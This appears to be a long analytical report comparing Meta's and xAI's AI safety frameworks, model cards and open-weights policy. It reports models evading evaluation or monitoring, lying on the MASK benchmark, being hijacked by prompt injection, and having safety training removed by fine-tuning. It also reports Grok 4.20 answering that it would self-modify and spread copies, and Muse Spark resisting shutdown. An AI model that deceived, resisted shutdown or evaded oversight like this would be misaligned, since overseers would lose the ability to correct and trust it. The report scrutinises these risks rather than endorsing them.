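Meta's 2025 framework did not include loss of control, which the company added in 2026. Meta considers whether people would lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it afterwards, rather than trying to predict how an AI system might cause a disaster on its own. A model could defeat evaluation by behaving well only when it detects a test, and could defeat monitoring by disabling the monitoring system or learning to evade it.

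Here too Meta begins with a quick check. A model reaches a checkpoint if, for instance, it can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more, or carry out a side task alongside its main one when the two have competing objectives. Meta then runs harder tests, such as whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer at the company. For Meta to conclude that AI progress itself is speeding up, models would have to reach the ceiling of at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields within an 18-month period, each time within six months of the benchmark's release.

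Meta also checks how a model tends to behave. One of its tests is MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a question when it has a reason to lie with its answer when asked neutrally, which is meant to show what it believes. Meta's example of an acceptable score is at least 40%. That figure appears to be the share of cases in which the model does not lie. If so, a model could lie in 60% of cases and pass. Meta applies this limit only to models that have reached a checkpoint, treats it as one piece of evidence among several, and expects to revise it. xAI's framework also sets a MASK limit, which critics singled out as lax, but Meta's is numerically more permissive.

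### xAI's draft and the missed deadline

xAI (2025) published a draft *Risk Management Framework* on 10 February 2025, a week after Meta's. It was to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and xAI promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) reissued the draft on 20 February with the same promise. The finished version is from 20 August, which is three months late even when counted from the reissue.

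xAI launched Grok 4 during the delay. The launch came with no model card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July. The card that eventually appeared, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), has the same date as the finished framework. In it xAI reported that Grok 4 had "superhuman performance" on two tests of practical biology and that biology was its area of highest concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while human experts averaged 22%. The public had been using the model for over a month by then.

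The draft would not have covered Grok 4 even if xAI had finished it on time with its scope unchanged, because the model was already in development when the company wrote the draft. Training of Grok 4 began around September 2024, according to a data disclosure attached to xAI's December framework (xAI, 2025). The first model on xAI's list to begin training after the draft came out was Grok 4.1, which started around May 2025.

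### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI's August 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) covers two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC to identify five critical steps an attacker would have to complete: planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out laboratory methods. Filters scan conversations for material on these topics and block the reply. For cyberattacks, xAI relied only on training its models to refuse requests with clear criminal intent, on the grounds that outside testers had found the models weaker than human professionals.

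xAI set one numerical limit for each broad risk. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, and their dishonesty rate on MASK must be below 1 in 2. xAI calls both its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". It said it planned to add more.

These limits had an advantage over most of what Meta had published by then, because a reader could compare them directly with a test result. It is more doubtful whether they measured the right things. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, which seems broadly right. It is better for a model to lie less under pressure, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model could sabotage its monitors, copy itself elsewhere or speed up AI research. The 1-in-20 limit is more relevant, since it concerns the help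 that a would-be poisoner or bioterrorist would want, but only xAI and its partners know what questions are in the set.

### Taking Grok 4.1 through the limits

Grok 4.1 came closest to a breach. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on 17 November, reports MASK dishonesty rates of 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that doesn't. Both are under xAI's 50% limit, but the previous generation, Grok 4, had scored 43%. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. The reasoning version could easily have exceeded the limit with a different set of questions.

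xAI published how often Grok 4.1's input filter missed restricted queries. The filter missed 3% of the biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, so Grok 4.1 was within the 5% limit. When testers added prompt injection (text designed to trick a system into ignoring its rules), the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. xAI's framework has no rule on whether the limit applies under attack. If it does, the filter alone was not enough to meet it, but Grok 4.1 may still have complied because the model behind the filter may have refused some of the questions that got through. xAI did not publish a combined figure for the filter and the model.

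If the MASK result had been 51%, xAI should not have released Grok 4.1 in that form, because the limit is a criterion for deployment. The framework does not specify what should happen next or who would decide, and it does not require xAI to stop training, tighten security or tell anyone outside the company. The easiest remedy would have been to change the system prompt. xAI reported in Grok 4's card that instructing the model in its system prompt to be honest had lowered its rate of lying, and it tested Grok 4.1 with the production system prompt in place. xAI could have added a firmer instruction, run the test again and released the same underlying model.

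xAI's section on deployment decisions left a second way around the limits. It said that for some releases the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Its example was reasonable, since it described a model with strong hacking abilities that xAI might give to trusted defenders. But the wording covers any "type of release", and xAI would not have to tell anyone outside the company about the exception.

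Within a week, xAI may have made something like an exemption to its loss-of-control rule. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, describes a model for programming tools that works through a task by repeatedly calling other software. In the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the same critic objected that xAI was apparently treating this kind of coding as outside the rule's scope, although the MASK limit has no condition about how a customer uses the model. It seems strange to leave out a model that acts on its own with access to a computer.

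### How xAI dropped the numbers

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the law passed as SB 53. It kept both numerical limits. Its definition of a catastrophe became wider, from more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage to the California standard of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or the same sum in damage from one incident. The new version also has "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks, who carry out periodic audits to make sure the company follows the framework. xAI promised to consider catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model extensively inside the company. These are improvements, although the people who audit the work are also the people responsible for it.

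The xAI (2026) version that took effect six months later, on 30 June, contains neither limit. It borrows much of its structure and terminology from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI now promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after allowing a margin of safety. xAI refers to risk tiers for each category but does not publish them.

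Parts of xAI's document are stronger than before. Finding the risks acceptable is now a condition for developing a model as well as for releasing it, and xAI has removed the passage about benefits outweighing a benchmark result. It commits to a full assessment at least once a year. It also changed its position on hacking. In December it relied on its models being weaker than professionals, but by June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, exploit development and running campaigns.

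But readers can no longer check any of it. Under the old rule, anyone could see that Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. Under the new one, xAI could have reported the same result, or a worse one, and called it acceptable. The institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D, with some credit for its useful thresholds, but xAI had replaced that document before the grade came out.

### What xAI published with each Grok

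After Grok 4, xAI started publishing cards on time or nearly on time, and they follow a similar pattern. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared on 7 April, while the numerical limits were still in force. The results from three of the cards compare as follows.

| Test | xAI's limit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, dishonest answers | Under 50% | 43% | 49% | 27% (modified test) |
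| Restricted biology questions missed by filter | Under 5% answered | No figure | 3% | No figure |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks not refused | None | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, successful hijackings | None | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | None | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges solved | None | 43% | 39% | 53% |

AgentHarm measures whether a model will carry out plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud, when it can use tools. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Grok 4.20 did much worse than its predecessor on both, but xAI had set no limits for either benchmark, so neither result triggered a response. xAI used nearly identical words in both models' cards, reporting that the model refused most AgentHarm requests and that safety training had greatly improved its robustness to attack.

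The improvement on MASK is hard to interpret. xAI used a modified version of the test for Grok 4.20 and compared the result with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published the previous August for the standard version. If it reused the old number, the two scores come from different tests. The card also has no figure for restricted queries, only the statement that the filter refuses almost all direct requests, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether Grok 4.20 met the 1-in-20 limit.

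xAI also reported results that a company trying to look good might have left out. It built an automated audit that puts a model into elaborate scenarios and records whether it behaves badly. When a customer's system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. In an open-ended part of the audit, when testers asked what Grok would do without any duties or constraints, its answers included modifying itself, increasing its own intelligence and spreading copies. Answers like these say little about what a model would do, but xAI did publish them.

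The later cards are longer and cover more subjects. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on jailbreaks, child safety, weapons-related refusals and self-harm, and includes another variant of the MASK honesty test, "MASK-Rectified". xAI released the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* on 12 August 2026 and revised it five days later to correct the results for MASK, a hacking benchmark and two other tests. MASK has now appeared in at least three forms, which makes it hard to track Grok's honesty over time.

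### What Meta published with Llama and Muse

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its 2025 framework had no criteria for when to publish one. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises a "preparedness report" in connection with each frontier release, with its test results, the safeguards it added, its reasons for deployment and an overview of how it protects the model weights. Meta can redact trade secrets but must explain why, as far as it safely can.

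So far Meta has kept to this for the Muse Spark models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers all three risk areas in the framework and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable for use inside the Meta AI assistant. When Meta added a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, it published a separate assessment, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which found that the extra reasoning did not move the model to a higher level. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July.

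Meta has also not yet fulfilled its April commitment to publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave, including how honest they should be and whether they should accept being shut down. It set no date for publication, and the institute's reviewers found no spec when they graded the company two months later.

### Which tests are missing

The two companies' reports leave different gaps.

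| Area | xAI, Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge and troubleshooting benchmarks | Tested; high risk before safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Benchmarks; outside testers for Grok 4 | Tested |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No test results | Not one of the three risk areas |
| Loss of control | Honesty, sycophancy; sabotage audit for Grok 4.20 | Tested; Muse Spark 1.1 rated moderate or lower |
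| Harmful manipulation | One simple persuasion game | Not tested |
| Automating AI research | No published results | Part of the loss-of-control rules |
| Human uplift trial | None on the flagship | None on the flagship |

Both companies give much the same reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. Building one requires materials that governments control closely, so lack of information is not the main obstacle. xAI adds that its models are unlikely to have learned sensitive information in training, since governments restrict it. Meta treats the subject as an emerging area and says it will keep consulting experts on whether and how to test for it. This position is defensible for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological ones, since a crude device that spreads radioactive material is much easier to build than a bomb.

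xAI tests for manipulation with MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word. Grok 4.1 never won, and Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time. xAI concluded that its models pose no significant risk from persuasion, though it conceded that the test is "particularly simple". Losing a simple game is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the game has little in common with the long conversations people have with chatbots. Meta is in a worse position because it has no test for manipulation, which matters a good deal for a company with billions of users.

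xAI's biology and chemistry tests mostly measure what a model knows, and on most of them Grok 4.20 matched or beat the human baseline. In the card xAI responded by noting that the model was broadly similar to other frontier models, and it made the same argument about hacking, where Grok 4.20 did not exceed the current frontier. This is an appeal to marginal risk. It has some merit when rivals' models are already on sale, but if every company reasons this way, none of them will ever find its own model too dangerous.

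xAI also uses outside testers, though the public learns little about their work. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 to unnamed evaluators, who tested its refusals and audited it for deception and scheming. It published neither their findings nor their names, and they did not have the final model. For Grok 4 it summarised outside hacking tests in one sentence.

### Checking the rules against conduct

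Outsiders can detect some breaches of a framework from the documents alone. xAI missed its own deadline, released Grok 4 without a model card and left out the figure that would show whether Grok 4.20 met a limit. Other breaches could be detected only from inside the company. Meta promises, for example, to keep certain evaluations hidden from the teams that train its models, so that they cannot train to the test. If a team got hold of them before a launch, outsiders would see only good scores. Nor can outsiders tell whether xAI's risk owners have audited the company's compliance since December.

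Careful readers can catch some mistakes in these documents. xAI wrote in Grok 4.20's model card that the model did worse than people on a test of genetic cloning problems, but the card's table shows the model scoring 67% and people 60%. The statement was true of Grok 4.1, and xAI appears to have copied it without checking. The error makes Grok 4.20 look less capable in biology than xAI's test found.

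Readers could not have detected an earlier mistake by xAI because the test prompts are private. In Grok 4's card, xAI reported that the model had answered none of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Three months later, while testing Grok 4.1, the company discovered that the earlier evaluation had used only the English prompts. It disclosed this in the new card and published multilingual results for Grok 4.1, which answered 5% to 7% of the requests.

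## Meta's open-weights strategy and what leaders say about catastrophic risk

Meta's framework lets the company decide whether to publish a model's weights. Between 2023 and 2026, Meta went from publishing nearly everything to withholding its best model, and then to publishing some models while withholding stronger ones. Zuckerberg gave his reasons at each stage, so we can compare his statements with what Meta did. We can do the same for Musk and xAI, because Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive.

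### From Llama to Muse

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. That July it let businesses download and use Llama 2, though any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that a model with restrictions on its use isn't open source. "Open weights" is the more accurate term, although Zuckerberg still says "open source".

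Zuckerberg set out his case for open models in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. His argument was partly commercial. Apple's rules had constrained Meta's phone apps for years, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. Meta made its money from advertising, so giving models away cost it little. He also argued that openness was safer, for reasons discussed below. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April, he had said Meta would stop publishing its models if a qualitative change in what they could do made publishing them irresponsible.

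A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In his July 2025 letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also wrote that the benefits should be shared as broadly as possible. Nolan (2025) reported the letter as an acknowledgement of risk in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*.

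Meta was reorganising its AI work at the time. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld its weights. People could use it through the Meta AI assistant, and a few partners got a private preview for building their own products. Fortune pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

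On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, Davison reported in *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers. The stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

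| Release | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Gave them to approved researchers; they leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published, with limits on use |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published, with limits on use |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published, with limits on use |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published under Apache 2.0 |
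| Autumn 2026 | Muse Wonder | Withheld |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published under Meta's own licence |

It is hard to tell whether Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. The model was rated high-risk before safeguards, the kind of result Zuckerberg had said might stop a release. But The Next Web (2026) thought the more candid explanation was that Meta was behind its rivals and did not want to share its technical advances with them. Meta published a later model in the same line in October, only six months afterwards, which counts somewhat against the safety explanation. Meta may also have wanted time to prepare safeguards for a downloadable version.

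### The case for publishing weights

One argument for open weights is that outsiders find flaws a developer misses. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used open models, including one built from Llama, to generate strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The strings also worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies learned of the weakness because researchers could experiment freely on other developers' models, although criminals could have run the same experiments.

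Zuckerberg's main argument, which he made in 2024, is that governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check as long as everyone has similar models, because they have more computing power than criminals do. He expanded on this in August 2026 in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same applies to hacking, because widely available AI would help people find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

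There is some evidence for this in cybersecurity. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, said it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model in July 2026 because closed models restrict cybersecurity work (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Having to ask a company for permission puts a defender at a disadvantage during an attack.

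The argument works less well for biology. A software company can send out a repair within hours, but a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, so defenders' extra computing power doesn't protect people right away. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg acknowledges that the same abilities could help people design medicines or harmful compounds. But he argues that harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades and have rarely become a significant issue, and that governments should control physical materials and approve new cures faster. If harmful examples emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could then change its next release, but it could not withdraw models people had already downloaded.

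Distributing AI widely also doesn't require publishing weights. Meta offers closed Muse models through a free assistant. With open weights, users don't depend on a provider that can change the model or cut off access. That independence is a substantial benefit for a journalist under an authoritarian government, but a smaller one than having AI at all.

The third argument is that open weights add little danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines, given existing defences. They reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, biological weapons and voice cloning, and concluded that most had not made this comparison. If a model gives instructions that are already in a library, its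 answer is weak evidence that publishing the model is dangerous. They did find solid evidence of added harm from open image generators, which people used to make sexual images of real people without consent. Grok later produced such images from a closed system, so withholding weights doesn't prevent this harm by itself, although the developer of a closed model can switch the feature off.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a trial in which pairs of volunteers spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Those who used the model did no better than those who had only the internet. The result supported publishing Llama 3 but doesn't support publishing much stronger models, and Meta has not run a similar trial on its 2026 flagship.

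### What a developer cannot take back

One argument against open weights is that a release cannot be undone. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chatbot from an early Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to stop the researchers. A developer that finds a serious problem in an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch.

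Retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing requests can also be quick and cheap. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov reported removing the safety training from the smallest Llama 3 model in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in half an hour, using a single graphics processor. Muse Spark Open is more than ten times larger than the 70-billion-parameter model, so altering it takes far more equipment and fewer people can do it. But one person who succeeds can post the altered copy for everyone else. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the support for retraining that came with Meta's release. Such tools are normal for open models and have many legitimate uses, and adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download it.

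Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure the worst-case risks of releasing them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. The retrained model was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the models.

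This is better evidence than a refusal score because it assumes that the refusals will fail. But OpenAI tested its own product, and an outsider with better methods or more money might have got further. The conclusion is also specific to gpt-oss, a fairly weak model by 2026 standards. The test is mainly useful as a precedent for what a developer can check before an irreversible release.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards survive retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported a training method that withstood many such attacks, but Qi and colleagues (2024) showed that modest changes to the attacks could defeat it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing dangerous biology from the training data. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters,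 and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example by a search tool. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because hacking knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

### How the arguments apply to Muse Spark Open

Only some of the protections that Meta relied on for Muse Spark in April 2026 would remain if people could download the model's weights and run it themselves. The refusal training would remain, but the systems for detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over time would not. Meta also measured the model's 98% refusal rate on bioweapons questions in the deployed product, so that figure can't be assumed to apply to a downloaded copy.

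Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason, that the results show strong safeguards, and that the model met the thresholds in its framework. Its October announcement included no results for a deliberately retrained version of the model. Meta published a model card and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would matter more for this model than it did for gpt-oss, because earlier Muse Spark models received high-risk ratings.

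The best defence of the release is that similar models were already available. In April Meta had compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tests of the difficult steps in making chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the biological steps, against 56.3 for the best open model. It led by 66.7 to 53.3 on the chemical steps, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. If those scores are a fair guide, publishing Muse Spark would have given a bioweapons developer little new help. The other two open models were far behind, though, and both scored zero on the chemical steps. The added risk of a release therefore depends heavily on which models competitors have already published, and each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged.

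By October the best open models may have been further ahead of Meta's. On one coding benchmark in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85. Coding scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build weapons, but they suggest that the public already had access to the level of general ability Meta was releasing.

The American government is unlikely to settle the question before a release. The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. This seems backwards for safety, since a developer can still fix a closed model after release. The public would have to rely on Meta's own evaluation and whatever outsiders discover after the weights are released.

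For Llama-era models, the evidence mostly supported Zuckerberg, because critics could rarely show that a model helped a criminal more than a search engine did. The evidence is more evenly balanced for models that their developer rates as high risk. Meta can reasonably point to comparable open models, but its claim that the safeguards reduce the danger is weak unless they still work after the model is retrained.

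### Yann LeCun and the change of leadership

For most of the Llama period, Meta's best-known voice on these questions was Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who founded the company's AI research lab in 2013 and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He doubted that AI would become a catastrophic threat, partly because he thinks that making language models bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He argues that these models, which learn mainly from text, lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan.

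LeCun also thinks people wrongly assume that intelligent machines would want power. He says humans want to dominate because they evolved that drive as a social species, and that engineers could build AI systems that pursue only the goals people set, within limits people choose. He often compares making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by refining them over decades and could not have done before the engine existed. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that warnings about AI's threat to humanity were "complete B.S."

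His argument about language models concerns how soon dangerous AI could exist, and he could be right about their limits but wrong about the risk of misuse. A criminal needs a model that is good at one task, not one that understands the world as a person does. The usual reply to his point about motives is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Meta's April report on Muse Spark offers some support for that reply. In controlled tests, the model showed some tendency towards self-preservation and resistance to being shut down, which nobody at Meta had set out to give it. It may have been imitating stories in its training data, and Meta judged the behaviour to be within acceptable limits.

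LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company building AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had noticed a change of attitude at Meta. But LeCun's views were always a poor guide to how Meta tested its products. He worked on long-term research while other teams built the later Llama models, and Meta published its first safety framework while he was still its chief scientist.

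Wang came to Meta with very different public views. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt in March 2025 while still at Scale AI, treats advanced AI as a national security problem and warns that terrorists could use it to make weapons and that people could lose control of it. As Meta's chief AI officer, Wang now has authority over risk levels and releases. Having written about these dangers, he is probably more likely to take a bad test result seriously, but he also has to deliver the products that justify Meta's investment in his lab.

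### Zuckerberg's theory of safety

Zuckerberg's tone differs from Wang's. In July 2026 he began a publicity campaign with an advertisement accusing others in AI of promoting fear, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). He published his August essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). He also told the reporter Mike Allen that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discuss (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

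In the essay, he calls loss of control the ultimate question. He rejects aligning one benevolent superintelligence with human values, because people disagree about values and any single system would have to favour some people over others. He would instead have many AI agents, each serving its own user, compete with and restrain one another. He considers it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

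Zuckerberg's argument is serious as politics, and people who worry about catastrophe often share his fear of concentrated power, but it is less convincing about the technology. A billion agents can check one another only if each does what its user wants, and agents trained the same way may share a hidden flaw. Zuckerberg answers that people won't entrust sensitive tasks to agents that act against their interests, so widespread adoption would show that developers had solved alignment. But people often adopt products that serve them badly, and an AI system that concealed its aims would seem trustworthy until it acted on them.

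He is franker about AI systems that improve themselves. He writes that any lab that refuses to give such a system substantial computing power will fall behind, and one that becomes efficient enough could outmatch everyone else combined. He proposes that the main companies commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to goals that people set, but he gives no figure and doesn't say how to check that competitors comply.

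By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development, though the Future of Life Institute noted that they would do so only if competitors in several countries stopped too. Zuckerberg has resisted the idea. In the August essay he warned that even a one-month delay to American releases could help foreign rivals, but conceded that extra time might sometimes lead to safer solutions. In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A voluntary delay is better evidence of caution than an essay, because the company gives something up. It would be stronger evidence if Meta published what it found and what it changed.

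### Musk's warnings and xAI's conduct

Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and the next year he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which now gives his company an F. In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He has repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility of a bad outcome because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

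Musk says he is building AI despite the risks because a truth-seeking system would be safer than one trained to be polite. He argues that it would be curious about humanity and want to preserve it. But curiosity may not protect people, since scientists dissect many things they are curious about. Grok's results on the MASK honesty test also raise doubts about his theory.

Musk's policy record is more consistent with his warnings. In August 2024 he endorsed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and could have made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have imposed costs on xAI, but also on the rivals Musk was trying to catch.

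xAI also signed part of the EU's code of practice in 2025. It accepted the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most powerful models, but it rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright and called the copyright rules an overreach. The part it signed seems to have influenced its June 2026 framework, though that is also the version without numerical limits.

Musk's companies have accepted several rules about catastrophic risk and fought rules about data, copyright and speech. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. The next day xAI revised its safety framework to comply with a different California law, SB 53. X had already sued Minnesota over a law against election deepfakes. Musk has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it abandoned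 its founding mission. That complaint fits his long-standing views, but he now competes with OpenAI, which he co-founded, so the lawsuit doesn't show whether he is acting on principle or out of rivalry.

xAI's support for safety laws makes its practice harder to excuse. A company that backed SB 1047 in 2024 understood what a safety plan was for, yet it released Grok 4 the following summer without a model card. The institute lists xAI with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders' public messages diverge from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation.

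### Meta's campaign against regulation

Meta refused to sign any of the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show compliance in some other way.

Signing the code is a weak predictor of a company's grade. Mistral signed the whole code and finished last in the July 2026 index, while Meta refused and finished fourth. Meta has also spent heavily to influence lawmakers, though its objection to the code could still be sincere. In August 2025 it created a political committee in California that planned to spend about $20 million supporting candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and a month later it launched another for other states.

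Many of Zuckerberg's policy proposals in the August essay would benefit Meta directly. He wants fewer restrictions on training data, faster construction of data centres, no delays to releases, and legal protection for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He also offers to give the government unfinished versions of new models and provide engineers to help protect critical systems. This offer would be a greater burden on Meta, and it is specific enough for outsiders to check whether Meta carries it out.

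### What leaders' statements can show

Leaders' opinions are a poor measure of safety practice. While LeCun was at Meta, those opinions would have suggested that xAI had the stronger safety programme, but by December 2024 Meta had tested its models for dangerous capabilities and xAI had published no substantive tests. Leaders also speak to investors, recruits and regulators, so both alarm and reassurance can serve a company's interests. Musk's warnings may have helped xAI attract people who wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI, and Zuckerberg's optimism helps him argue against rules that would slow Meta down.

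A writer for Tech Policy Press made a similar complaint about Zuckerberg's essay. The writer contrasted his warnings about concentrated power with the layoffs of his 2023 "year of efficiency", when he told non-engineering teams to become leaner, and wondered how many of the staff who worked on responsible technology remained. The layoffs alone don't show that Meta's current safety team is too small.

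Statements are more useful when they commit a company to dated, observable actions. Zuckerberg promised in August to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and Meta did so about nine weeks later. He also promised in the essay that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, powers they did not have under the April framework. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors, so the board would be a limited check on him. If Meta publishes the criteria, outsiders could at least compare them with the evaluation report it promised for Muse Spark Open.

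## What staff accounts and survey answers show about internal practice

Employees know things that a published framework leaves out, such as how many colleagues work on safety and whether managers listen to them. Little of this reaches the public from either company. Information from inside xAI has come from former employees, anonymous interviews, and the company's 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Meta has had named whistleblowers, and it answered the survey in 2026.

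### Who worked on safety at xAI

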